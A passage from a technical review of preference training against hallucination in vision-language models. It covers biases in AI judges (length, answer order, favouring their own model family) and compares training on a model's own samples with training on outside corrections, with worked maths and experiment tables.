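|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
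| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Average of all tests | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Almost every judge reacted strongly to an unrelated question, which a judge can detect from the text alone. Many barely reacted when the image was missing or wrong. In one case, the question required adding up figures in a scanned financial report, but the judge received a picture of elephants. It detected the mismatch but treated it as irrelevant, and checked only whether the answer was consistent with itself.

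Qwen2.5-VL-72B, ViPSy's default judge, did especially badly. But Lee and colleagues asked only how well an answer followed the instruction. The same model may rely more on the image with ViPSy's prompt, which is specifically about unsupported details.

In the first test, a judge shown a black image had to give a score even though it had nothing to check the answer against. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with three judges that could decline to score. GPT-5 mini declined in 9% of the black-image cases, and its result for the rest hardly changed, from 0.11 to 0.12.

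Other changes, such as adjusting the image's brightness or adding a caption to the question, shouldn't affect the score. Scores were fairly stable under these changes, with an average stability of 0.84 to 0.91, where 1 means no change.

Judges often favour the answer that gives more information. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. GPT-4o agreed with people on 66.5% of the pairs when it received the image and 65.5% when it didn't. It agreed on 85.3% of the pairs where people preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of those where they preferred the less informative one. People chose the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs, so a judge that always chose it would have agreed with them slightly more often than GPT-4o did.

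When Zou and colleagues asked the judges the original question directly, they often answered correctly, even though they had picked the wrong answer when judging. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes the same failure.

Length explains only part of this preference. The difference between GPT-4o's two agreement rates was 44.6 percentage points for pairs of nearly equal length and 59.0 for all pairs. Length also matters by itself. When Lee and colleagues padded 200 answers with redundant sentences, some of the five judges they tested strongly preferred the padded versions.

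A judge with these preferences would probably rank answer A, which is six sentences long and invents a child, above answer D, which is short but accurate. RLAIF-V's count of rejected claims has the opposite bias, towards short answers.

### Answer order

Lee and colleagues also showed the five judges pairs of answers in both orders. How often a judge kept to its choice varied widely.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, September 2026) is a larger study that used text prompts without images. Models from four families compared answers to 194 prompts, which gave 9,312 judgments. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed 55.4% of the verdicts. The rate ranged from 42.1% for Qwen to 78.8% for Gemma.

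Indecision alone can't explain reversal rates above 50%. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability *p* each time, its verdict reverses with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 0.5. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability *q* reverses its verdict with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)² when the answers are swapped. If Gemma judged this way, a rate of 78.8% would mean that it picked the first answer 88% of the time.

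These models date from 2024, and newer judges may be more consistent. Answer order could still affect ViPSy's results, because its judge receives eight answers at once. RLAIF-V's judge never compares two answers, so their order can't affect the result.

### Favouring one's own model family

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write one-sentence captions for 4,500 photographs. Each model then rated all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written captions for comparison and once without, which produced about 1.3 million scores.

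A model might rate its own captions highly because they are good. To separate quality from favouritism, Koyama and colleagues put the average scores in a table with one column per judge and one row per writer. They rescaled every column to the same mean and spread, to remove differences between strict and lenient judges, and then did the same for every row, to remove differences between good and bad writers. The resulting numbers show how many standard deviations each judge's adjusted score for a writer is above or below the judges' average for that writer.

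All 12 models favoured their own captions. Without the human-written captions, the favouritism score was 1.08 for GPT-4o, 1.84 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 3.03 for InternVL2.5-8B, which is close to the maximum of about 3.3 for a table of this size. But these scores don't show how many points the favouritism added, because even a tiny advantage produces a large score when the judges almost agree about a writer.

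Related models often favoured each other as well. Four models built on Qwen gave one another 12 scores, nine of which were above average. LLaVA-1.5-13B favoured two of its successors, perhaps because they inherited parts of its training.

Awuni and colleagues found family preferences in their text-only study too, although no model judged its own answers. Judges gave models from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did. After accounting for answer quality, Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 7.6 points. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would have made Qwen appear strongly biased (16.0 points) and Yi unbiased (−0.4), because Qwen wrote better answers.

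Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. Text from their own family was easier for judges to predict, and the estimated effect shrank by 61% when Awuni and colleagues accounted for predictability. This is only a correlation, and something else could make an answer both more predictable and better.

### When one model writes every answer

To see which biases matter for ranking a model's own samples, suppose that a judge's score is a simple sum:

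$$s = q + a + b\,\ell + c\,k + d\,o$$

Here *q* is the answer's accuracy, *a* the judge's preference for its author, *ℓ* its length, *k* the number of hedges and *o* its position in the prompt. The constants *b*, *c* and *d* are the strength of the judge's reaction to length, hedging and order. If two answers have the same author, *a* cancels:

$$s_1 - s_2 = (q_1 - q_2) + b(\ell_1 - \ell_2) + c(k_1 - k_2) + d(o_1 - o_2)$$

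This is an advantage over datasets such as VLFeedback, where a judge compares answers from different models. Samples from one model also tend to be similar in style, so they differ less in length and hedging, but some differences remain. A is about three times as long as D, although the same model wrote both. When two samples are almost equally accurate, even a weak bias can decide which one wins.

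Order bias does less damage than a preference for length or hedging if the pipeline shuffles the samples. It then produces wrong labels at random, which wastes training data but doesn't favour any style. A preference for length or hedging biases the labels in the same direction in every pair, so the trained model can learn it.

A judge's bias towards an author may not cancel out completely when all the answers come from one model, if the bias arises because the judge favours text it finds predictable. Some of a model's answers are more typical of its writing than others, and a judge from a related family might favour those. RLAIF-V used LLaVA-NeXT to judge answers from LLaVA-1.5, but it asked yes-or-no questions about single claims, which should limit this effect.

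The problem is greater when the trained model judges itself, because it may favour its most typical answers, including the hallucinations typical of them. In Koyama and colleagues' study, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a caption that mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the photograph, then gave it the highest possible score. Most other judges scored that caption below their own averages.

Authorship also matters when a judge compares a rewrite with the original sample. If GPT-4V corrected an answer and then judged both versions, a preference for its own wording would always favour the correction, even if it introduced a new error.

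A judge's style preference can matter again when the judge that labelled the training pairs later evaluates the trained model. By then, the model may have adopted that style, for example by hedging more often, and a better score could partly reflect that change.

### Reducing the biases

A pipeline can have the judge compare each pair in both orders and keep only the consistent verdicts. This filters out verdicts that simply follow position, but it doubles the number of calls and can discard a lot of data. With Awuni and colleagues' judges, more than half of the comparisons became ties. Another option is to train the judge. *MJ1* (2026) rewarded a judge for giving the same verdict when two images swapped places, which largely removed its order bias.

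**Equalising length** helps counter a preference for long answers, and RLAIF-V's filter does this for the dataset as a whole. But in Zou and colleagues' test, most of the preference for informative answers remained after length was equalised, and the paired answers in VLFeedback differed a lot in hedging despite being of similar length.

**Asking about single claims.** The yes-or-no questions in RLAIF-V contain no stock openers or filler, which may be one reason people agreed with its pairs more often than with pairs from whole-answer scores. Hedging could still cause errors when a language model splits the answer into claims. If that model treats "there might be a child" as an opinion and leaves it out, the judge never checks whether the image shows a child.

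**Correcting the answers first.** Zou and colleagues had the judge correct both answers against the image, merge the corrections into one text, and compare the original answers with it. GPT-4o's agreement with people rose from 66.5% to 75.8%. On pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, agreement rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still worse than guessing. The method took about twice as long and helped weaker judges less. When GPT-4o wrote its own reference answer without using the two candidates, overall agreement was 65.1%, slightly below the original 66.5%, because it sometimes rejected correct details that were missing from the reference.

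Lee and colleagues tried a prompt that made the judge inspect the question, the image and the answer separately. GPT-5 mini's sensitivity to a black image rose from 0.11 to 0.37, and to an unrelated image from 0.18 to 0.40. But its sensitivity to an unrelated question fell from 1.00 to 0.85, and harmless changes affected its scores slightly more.

Koyama and colleagues combined five models into one judge, weighting them to match human ratings. On its own, GPT-4o favoured its own captions by 1.08 standard deviations, and InternVL2.5-8B favoured its own by 3.03. The combined judge favoured those models' captions by only 0.23 and 0.34. It agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did on one benchmark and slightly less well on another. The choice of judges also matters. In Awuni and colleagues' study, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel when one judge was from the same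 model family as one of the two writers.

A mixed panel of judges has less favouritism to correct when all the samples come from a single model. It also can't remove a preference that all the judges share. Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 come from different companies, but all of them gave higher scores to the answers with hedges and filler, so averaging their scores would have kept the bias.

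## The theoretical case for and against training on a model's own answers

A pipeline can rank the trained model's own answers or bring in better ones from a person or a stronger model. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO can hardly learn from preferred answers that the trained model did not generate. Their argument shows that learning from such answers is slow, not that it is impossible. The main argument against using only the model's own answers is that they may all contain the same error.

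### The divergence argument

The argument has three premises:

1. DPO looks for the model with the best balance between a high reward and a small KL divergence from the reference model.
2. The divergence becomes very large if the trained model often gives an answer that the reference model almost never gives.
3. A preferred answer written by an outsider, such as GPT-4V, is an answer of this kind.

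Yang and colleagues conclude that the trained model can never learn to give the outsider's answer. The second premise follows from the definition of the divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x, m)\, \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, m)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, m)}$$

The sum covers every possible answer *y*. If the reference model's probability for one answer approaches 0 and the trained model's does not, the fraction grows without limit, and so does the divergence.

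But language models give every text some probability, so the divergence is never infinite, and it grows slowly as an answer becomes less likely. Suppose training raises an outsider's answer to 50% and shrinks all other answers in proportion. If the answer started at 1%, the divergence is 1.6. If it started at one in ten billion, which is a hundred million times less likely, the divergence is 10.8, only about seven times as large.

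### One update in numbers

Yang and colleagues also argue from the gradient. Without HSA-DPO's severity score, a training step on one pair changes the model's parameters in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \beta\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_l - h_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, m) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, m)\big]$$

As before, *h* is the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training. The factor in front of the square brackets sets the strength of the push. It starts at β/2 and shrinks as the preferred answer's *h* rises relative to the rejected answer's. An answer the model didn't write can become thousands of times more likely, which weakens the push, and still be too unlikely for the model ever to give it.

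A toy example shows how much this matters. Suppose the model has written "A brown dog lies" and can continue in only three ways. Training directly changes the model's score for each continuation. With β at 0.1 and a deliberately large step size of 20, the first update raises the preferred continuation's score by 1 and lowers the rejected one's by 1. In both versions below, the rejected continuation is "on the bench".

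| Continuation | Before | After one update, editor's wording preferred | After one update, model's own wording preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| "on the bench" (false) | 60% | 35.5% | 16.9% |
| "at his feet" (true, the model's usual wording) | 39.9% | 64.1% | 83.0% |
| "by his shoes" (true, an editor's wording) | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The model's own wording works better, as Yang and colleagues would predict. But training on the editor's version also makes the false statement much less frequent, because it lowers the probability of "on the bench" even while "by his shoes" remains rare. This may be why DPO on GPT-4V's rewrites still lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER from 34.7% to 22.6% in Yang and colleagues' own tests.

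The editor's wording doesn't stay rare either, and becomes the most likely continuation after nine updates. If it had started at one in ten billion, getting there would take roughly 200 updates, and by then each update would be about 2% of its original size. With a β of 0.5, even a wording that starts at 0.1% needs about 200 updates of the same initial size. So how hard an outsider's answer is to learn depends on β and the length of training as well as on its starting probability.

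### Measuring how unfamiliar an answer is

Yang and colleagues' threshold for on-policy answers applies to the probability of a whole answer, so the result depends mostly on length. If a model writes a 200-token answer with a probability of 0.8 per token, the whole answer has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. A 60-token answer from another source, with a probability of 0.6 per token, has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. A threshold between the two would classify the other source's answer as on-policy and the model's own answer as off-policy.

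The average log-probability per token is a fairer measure. Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, used it to compare two sets of corrections to 200 hallucinated answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B. GPT-4V's corrections scored clearly lower than the original answers. LLaVA's own corrections, made after other models had pointed out the errors, scored about the same as the originals. So another model's rewrites are less familiar to the model being trained. However, both correctors added details, so some of the difference may come from what GPT-4V added.

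Averaging log-probability over a whole answer can also make an important change look small. In a 100-token answer, replacing a word that has 60% probability with one that has 0.1% lowers the average by only 0.06, but that one word may be the whole correction.

Yang and colleagues measured how far training moved the 7B model, using the average divergence per token on 200 heavily revised answers. DPO alone moved it by 0.039. Their full method first trains the model to imitate the rewrites and reference answers, which moved it by 0.276, and then applies DPO, which moved it by another 0.025. If unfamiliar text were the main obstacle, DPO should have moved the model further after imitation had made the rewrites familiar. DPO may instead have moved the model little in both cases because its learning rate was 20 times lower than that for imitation. Imitation may also have left DPO less to change.

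### What the DPO loss leaves open

The first premise is only partly true. DPO's formula comes from an objective that penalizes divergence from the reference model over all answers, but the loss itself contains only the answers in the pairs. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two answers 50% of the time each and never gives the third. In the only training pair, the first answer is preferred to the second. A model can minimize the DPO loss by giving the first answer 10% of the time, the second never and the third 90% of the time, although its divergence from the reference model is then infinite.

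Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove more generally that DPO can't guarantee a bounded divergence from the reference model when that model leaves some answers uncovered. They also tested a version of DPO that adds a penalty on divergence, computed from fresh samples. On a text summarization task, the penalty reduced a small model's divergence from 44.9 with ordinary DPO to 27.1.

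The loss doesn't cap the probability of an outsider's preferred answer either. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that the model that minimizes the loss has the form

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here π_w and π_l are the shares of preferred and rejected answers that consist of the text *y*. With β at 0.1, an answer that is twice as common among the preferred answers as among the rejected ones gets 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times its original weight. A text that the model would not write itself may never appear among the rejected answers, in which case the fraction has no upper limit. In theory, such an answer could become dominant, but in practice training ends long before that.

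An answer from another source can be learnable in principle and still give an unreliable training signal. DPO's implicit reward for an answer is β times *h*. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), this reward is undefined if the answer's reference probability is exactly zero, and poorly calibrated if that probability is very small.

### When both answers become less likely

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) gives a condition under which DPO lowers the probability of the preferred answer too. After a small step of size η, the change in the preferred answer's log-probability is approximately

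$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) \approx \eta\, c\, \big(\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big)$$

*g_w* and *g_l* are the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, and *c* is the strength of the push. The product *g_w · g_l* is large when a change that makes one answer more likely also makes the other more likely. If it exceeds ‖*g_w*‖², pushing down the probability of the rejected answer also lowers the probability of the preferred one.

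Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that this can happen even with a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained the small text model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". In their theory, the preferred answer tends to lose more probability when the model represents the two answers similarly.

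Training on the model's own answers doesn't prevent preferred answers from becoming less likely, since samples from one model are often similar. A corrected rewrite may be even closer to the original. Yang and colleagues also saw this drop in likelihood and added a term to the loss to counteract it.

The fall in probability isn't always harmful. Song and colleagues construct a case in which both answers in a pair are mediocre, and DPO correctly moves probability to a better answer outside the training data. In the toy example, the probability taken from "on the bench" went mostly to the model's usual wording, which happened to be true. If that wording had been "under the bench", the update would mostly have replaced one false statement with another.

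Rejected answers from outside the model carry a different risk. Suppose an editor inserts the error "on a skateboard", which the model would write only 0.1% of the time, and the other two continuations are as likely as before. Without a push towards the preferred answer, a push of the same size against the inserted error raises "on the bench" from 60% to 64.8% and lowers "at his feet" from 39.9% to 35.2%. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and argues that on-policy rejected answers reduce it because the model already gives them fairly high probability. The push towards the preferred answer can offset the effect, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports that it also affects vision-language models when the rejected answers are too easy to recognize as bad.

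Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, go further and argue that off-policy training can't displace the hallucination a model is most likely to produce. This is plausible for inserted errors, because training never directly lowers the probability of that hallucination. It doesn't hold for corrected rewrites, where the rejected answers are the model's own. In the toy example, one update with the editor's wording made "at his feet" more likely than "on the bench".

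### The benefit of fresh samples

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that fresh samples help most when the reference model rarely produces the best answers. As the model improves, it samples better answers, which the next round of training can build on. This broader argument for on-policy data doesn't depend on the divergence.

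They tested this by training text models towards answers of a certain length. Fresher samples clearly helped when the goal was the shortest possible answer, which the reference model rarely gave, but made little difference when the goal was an answer of typical length. These tests used reinforcement learning, with new samples throughout training. A pipeline that samples once and then runs DPO gets less of this benefit than RLAIF-V, which collects new answers in each of its four rounds.

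The best source can also change during training. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, compared a model's own answers with answers from an existing dataset, using DPO on text models. The table shows how many percentage points each source added to the model's win rate against reference answers:

| Model and stage | Own answers | Existing dataset |
|---|---|---|
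| Llama-3-8B, first round | +9.5 | +3.1 |
| Zephyr-7B, first round | +5.6 | +12.7 |
| Zephyr-7B, second round, after a first round on the dataset | +12.5 | +3.0 |

Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied answers to learn what people prefer, and later benefits more from high-quality answers of its own. A weak vision-language model might therefore do better with outside answers at first.

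### Errors that every sample shares

Ranking can only favour an accurate statement if at least one sample contains it or leaves out the false one. If an error appears in a share *p* of the model's answers to one prompt, the chance that *n* samples include at least one without it is

$$P = 1 - p^n$$

| Share of answers with the error | 2 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 9.8% | 40.1% |

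If a model makes an error half the time, ten samples will almost always include an answer without it. If it makes the error 95% of the time, ten samples usually won't include one, and it would take 45 to have a 90% chance of getting one. If the model invents a child in every sampled description of a man and his dog, the judge can still rank the descriptions by their other errors, but the preferred one will also mention the child.

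The share of answers that contain a given error has to be calculated separately for each image. A model that makes the error in half of its answers overall might make it every time for half of the images and never for the rest. In that case, sampling more answers for each image would not produce a useful contrast.

Yu, Xu and colleagues drop every prompt for which all samples contain a hallucination, which keeps shared errors out of the preferred answers. With ten samples per prompt, this would remove about 60% of the prompts on which the model makes an error 95% of the time, so the training data would contain few examples of the model's most persistent errors.

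A rewrite needs only one sample, because the editor can delete the child from it. In the toy example, there is only a 1% chance that ten samples would include "by his shoes". If an editor supplied that wording, DPO could make it the most likely continuation in nine updates. Rewriting therefore has a clear advantage for persistent errors, unless the correct wording is so unlikely that DPO learns it too slowly.

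Ranking may still reduce shared errors indirectly. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two weak answers and end up better than both. One test used a text model that normally wrote about six bold sections per answer. It trained on pairs in which both answers had fewer sections than that, and the answer with more was preferred. Training with DPO increased the number of sections the model wrote, while training it to imitate the preferred answers reduced the number. Similarly, a model that learns to leave out doubtful objects in general might also stop inventing the child.

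Several rounds of sampling can also help. If training on other images lowers the share of answers that contain a particular error from 95% to 80%, the chance that at least one of ten new samples avoids the error rises from 40% to 89%.

### Details the trained model cannot see

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, argue that rewrites and descriptions by a stronger model also teach the trained model to guess. If the stronger model mentions a small computer mouse that the trained model can't make out, the trained model can only learn that a mouse is likely near a laptop. It may then mention a mouse where there is none.

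To test this, they had Qwen3-VL-8B describe images in detail and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to imitate between 2,500 and 10,000 of the descriptions. LLaVA's F1 on POPE fell below its original 85.9, and fell further with more data. On AMBER, a larger share of the objects it mentioned were invented.

This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because longer descriptions could explain the AMBER result, and training only on descriptions might make a model worse at POPE's yes-or-no questions. A fairer test would compare these descriptions with equally long ones that mention only what LLaVA can see. Imitating a stronger model doesn't always do harm. Yang and colleagues' imitation step lowered the hallucination rate on AMBER from 34.7% to 23.2%, perhaps because GPT-4V made only small changes to what LLaVA had written.

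The test also involved imitation rather than ranking. A judge that only ranks adds no details of its own, but it can still reward lucky guesses. Suppose the trained model sees a blurry shape next to a laptop, and in 70% of such images the shape is a mouse. The judge can tell which of these images contain a mouse, but the trained model can't.

The effect then depends on what the judge rewards. Under RLAIF-V's count of rejected claims, a correct mention of the mouse ties with saying nothing and a wrong one loses, so training discourages the guess. A judge that rewards correct detail would prefer the mention in 70% of the pairs. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO makes an answer more likely as long as it wins more often than the current model implies. With β at 0.1, the implied win rate reaches 70% only once the odds of mentioning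 the mouse are about 4,800 times their original value. A model that used to mention it in 30% of its answers would then do so almost every time, and would be wrong in 30% of these images.

Chen and colleagues' method, OSCAR, uses the trained model as a judge, as Han and colleagues' self-consistency method does. Chen and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 images, then asked it whether each object it had invented was in the image. Removing the objects it denied lowered the share of descriptions with an invented object from 49% to 36%.

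A judge that sees no more than the trained model can't reward details that only a stronger model would see, but it also misses many errors. In this test, invented objects fell from 14.3% of mentions before the removal to 9.3% after, which implies that LLaVA denied only about four in ten of them. The test also left out correctly mentioned objects, which LLaVA might sometimes have denied as well. OSCAR also checks complete descriptions against the dataset's object labels, so it doesn't rely on the model's judgement alone.

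## Training experiments that change the answers' source or the judge

Theory doesn't settle whether a model learns more from its own answers or from better answers from another source. Several teams have tested this by changing who writes the answers while keeping most of the training the same. Others have kept the answers and changed the judge. Models usually did better when trained on their own answers, and also when the labels were more accurate, but few of these experiments changed only one thing.

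The results below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B unless another model is named. Object HalBench and AMBER figures give the share of answers that contain an invented object.

### Own samples and human corrections

For RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues took the images and prompts of the RLHF-V dataset, in which people had corrected faulty answers, and trained the model on three different sets of pairs:

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Object HalBench | Accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions |
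|---|---|---|---|
| Human correction | The faulty original, by another model | 28.5% | 76.4% |
| Human correction | LLaVA's own sample | 25.7% | 73.3% |
| LLaVA's own sample | LLaVA's own sample | 10.1% | 80.1% |

Before training, the model invented an object in 54.5% of its answers and got 73.5% of the AMBER questions right. Using LLaVA's own samples only as the rejected answers made little difference, but using them as both the rejected and the preferred answers cut the share of answers with an invented object by more than half, even though the human corrections were better answers.

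However, none of the answers that people corrected came from LLaVA-1.5. Muffin and the original LLaVA wrote about two-thirds of them. In the middle row, every preferred answer therefore differs from the rejected one in author as well as accuracy, so DPO can reduce its loss just by learning to tell the two styles apart. Yu and colleagues suspect that this happened. Human corrections of LLaVA-1.5's own answers would share most of their wording with the originals and might work much better.

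Yu, Xu and colleagues made a similar swap in their study of on-policy data. Their training has two rounds. In the first, the preferred answer comes from an existing dataset and the rejected answer is a hallucinated one from the model. In the second, the updated model answers each prompt five times, and a classifier picks the preferred and rejected answers from those five. They also ran a version of the second round that replaced the preferred samples with the dataset's answers.

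The hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 13.7% with the model's own samples and 24.3% with the dataset's answers. On MMHal-Bench, the rates were 34% and 48%, a gap of about 13 questions. This is a cleaner test than RLAIF-V's because the prompts and the rejected answers stayed the same. But the preferred answers again differed in style as well as source.

The dataset's answers also worked far better in the second round than in the first, which lowered the Object HalBench rate only from 55.0% to 48.7%. The first round made the model's answers longer, which may have hidden part of its benefit, since longer answers have more room for invented objects. Either way, the comparison applies to a model that had already trained on outside answers. Zephyr-7B showed the same pattern in Sun, Li and colleagues' text-only experiments.

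Training on the model's own samples helped much less when the preferred sample could contain a hallucination. Yu, Xu and colleagues normally drop a prompt if all five samples contain a hallucination or if none does. Keeping these prompts nearly doubled the training data, but the hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 19.0% instead of 13.7%. On MMHal-Bench it was 65% instead of 34%, which is worse than the 61% before any training. This supports the objection that ranking can't correct errors that all the samples share, and suggests that training on pairs of such samples can do harm.

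### Answers from stronger models

Nam and Jeong tested whether stronger models could write the answers for ViPSy. Each writer received the same notes on the image and produced eight answers, from which the judge picked the best and the worst:

| Writer of the eight answers | Object HalBench | AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 51.3% | 36.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B itself | 4.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 21.6% | 18.5% |
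| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 30.6% | 24.3% |

LLaVA learned something from every source of answers, but much more from its own. One possible reason is that other models' wording differs from LLaVA's. Another is that when a different model writes both the preferred and rejected answers, LLaVA's own hallucinations never appear among the rejected ones. A strong model may also describe a simple photo correctly in all eight answers, and since ViPSy doesn't allow ties, the judge would then have to reject an accurate answer.

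Using stronger models did little harm when the training pairs contained none of their text. ViPSy's notes start from captions, which LLaVA normally writes. When one of the three stronger models wrote these captions instead, and LLaVA still wrote the eight answers, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench was between 4.0% and 6.6%.

The notes contributed a lot. When LLaVA wrote its samples without them, the rates were 7.6% on Object HalBench and 19.7% on AMBER. The AMBER rate was no better than the one with answers from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which did have the notes. On Object HalBench, LLaVA's own samples still gave a much better rate.

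Training on another model's answers can also work well. For RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues trained four other models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, on answers that OmniLMM had written and judged. Hallucinations fell in all four, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM. These results are evidence against a strict rule that DPO can't learn from another model's answers.

Yu and colleagues think that such data transfers best between models with similar errors. As evidence, they compared models' average scores on the eight types of question in MMHal-Bench. LLaVA-1.5's scores correlated at 0.81 with OmniLMM's, but at −0.09 with Muffin's and −0.08 with the original LLaVA's. Muffin and the original LLaVA were the two main sources of the human-corrected data. Each average covers only 12 questions, so these correlations are very uncertain. Still, the idea would also explain the ViPSy results if GPT-5 mini and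 the Qwen models make different mistakes from LLaVA.

### Making corrections more familiar

If unfamiliar wording is the problem, corrections should work better once the model has learned to write like the corrector. This is why OPA-DPO has the model imitate GPT-4V's corrections before DPO. Yang and colleagues tested the two steps separately and together:

| Training | 7B, AMBER | 7B, Object HalBench | 13B, AMBER | 13B, Object HalBench |
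|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 55.7% | 31.8% | 51.0% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 23.0% | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| Imitation only | 23.2% | 28.0% | 21.4% | 31.3% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 11.6% | 13.0% | 12.8% | 16.3% |

Both steps together clearly beat either one alone. The 7B model didn't improve by mentioning less, since its coverage on AMBER was about 48% with and without the imitation step.

But imitation lowers the rate by itself, so the combined result doesn't prove that imitation makes DPO more effective. A better test is to compare how much DPO lowers the rate with and without imitation. For the 7B model on AMBER, DPO lowered the rate by 12.1 percentage points without imitation and by 11.6 points after it. For the 13B model, the reductions were 4.3 and 8.6 points, which fits the theory better. On Object HalBench, DPO lowered the rate by fewer points after imitation in both models, though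 the rate was also lower before DPO started.

The run with both steps also had two extra passes through the data. A useful control would use those passes to train the model to imitate its own unedited answers, which would add training without exposing it to GPT-4V's wording.

Lim and colleagues avoid the problem by having the trained model write the corrections. In their method, AVES-DPO, two object detectors look for every object that an answer mentions. If the detectors disagree about an object, two Qwen3-VL models check it. They also check attributes and relations. LLaVA then uses the list of errors to rewrite its answer and adds details that it left out. The pipeline runs the same checks on the new version and discards it if it still fails after three attempts.

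Training on 5,200 of these pairs lowered the AMBER rate from 32.5% to 12.6%, but coverage fell from 50.5% to 40.8%. OPA-DPO, which uses GPT-4V's corrections, reached a similar rate with 47.9% coverage. The two methods differ in their images, loss and number of pairs, so this comparison can't show how much LLaVA's own wording helped, but it provides no evidence that self-written corrections are better.

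### Changing the scoring rule or the judge

The clearest evidence that label quality matters comes from another RLAIF-V experiment. Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA on equal amounts of data with different labels, and had people check some of the pairs:

| Labels | People agree | Object HalBench | F1 on AMBER's yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% | 86.0 |
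| OmniLMM 12B, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% | 78.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, whole-answer score | 66.7% | 53.1% | 77.7 |
| GPT-4V's ratings in VLFeedback | 92.3% | 37.9% | 82.6 |

Training with whole-answer scores barely improved on the starting rate of 54.5% and F1 of 77.7. When the same judge checked one claim at a time, training lowered the rate to 20.6%, so the form of the question mattered more here than which of the two open-weight judges was used.

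The 66.7% agreement may be no better than chance, because people counted as agreeing with the judge even when they found the two answers equally good. If a third of the pairs were ties, a judge that ordered answers at random would also reach 66.7%. That would explain why training on these labels had almost no effect.

The agreement figures are probably rough. The three for RLAIF-V's own pairs are all multiples of one-thirtieth, so Yu and colleagues may have checked as few as 30 pairs for each. In that case, the difference between 96.7% and 90.0% is two pairs. The training results are better evidence that LLaVA-NeXT was the better judge.

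VLFeedback differs from the other rows in that GPT-4V is the judge and other models wrote the answers. People agreed with its pairs about as often as with OmniLMM's, but the hallucination rate after training was somewhat higher (37.9% compared with 33.0%). This is consistent with LLaVA's own samples being easier to learn from, but the difference could also arise because GPT-4V's ratings cover more than accuracy or because the answers in each pair differ more in style.

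The same pipeline can give different results in different experiments. LLaVA-NeXT's claim-by-claim labels led to a rate of 20.6% in this experiment, 10.1% in the comparison with human corrections, and 13.3% in Yu and colleagues' comparison of the number of rejected claims with the share rejected. The prompts and the amount of training data probably differed.

In ViPSy, the choice of judge hardly mattered. Nam and Jeong had three models pick the best and worst answers:

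| Judge | Same choice as Qwen2.5-VL-72B | AMBER | Invented objects as a share of mentions, Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | – | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 98.4% | 9.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 95.8% | 9.6% | 2.2% |

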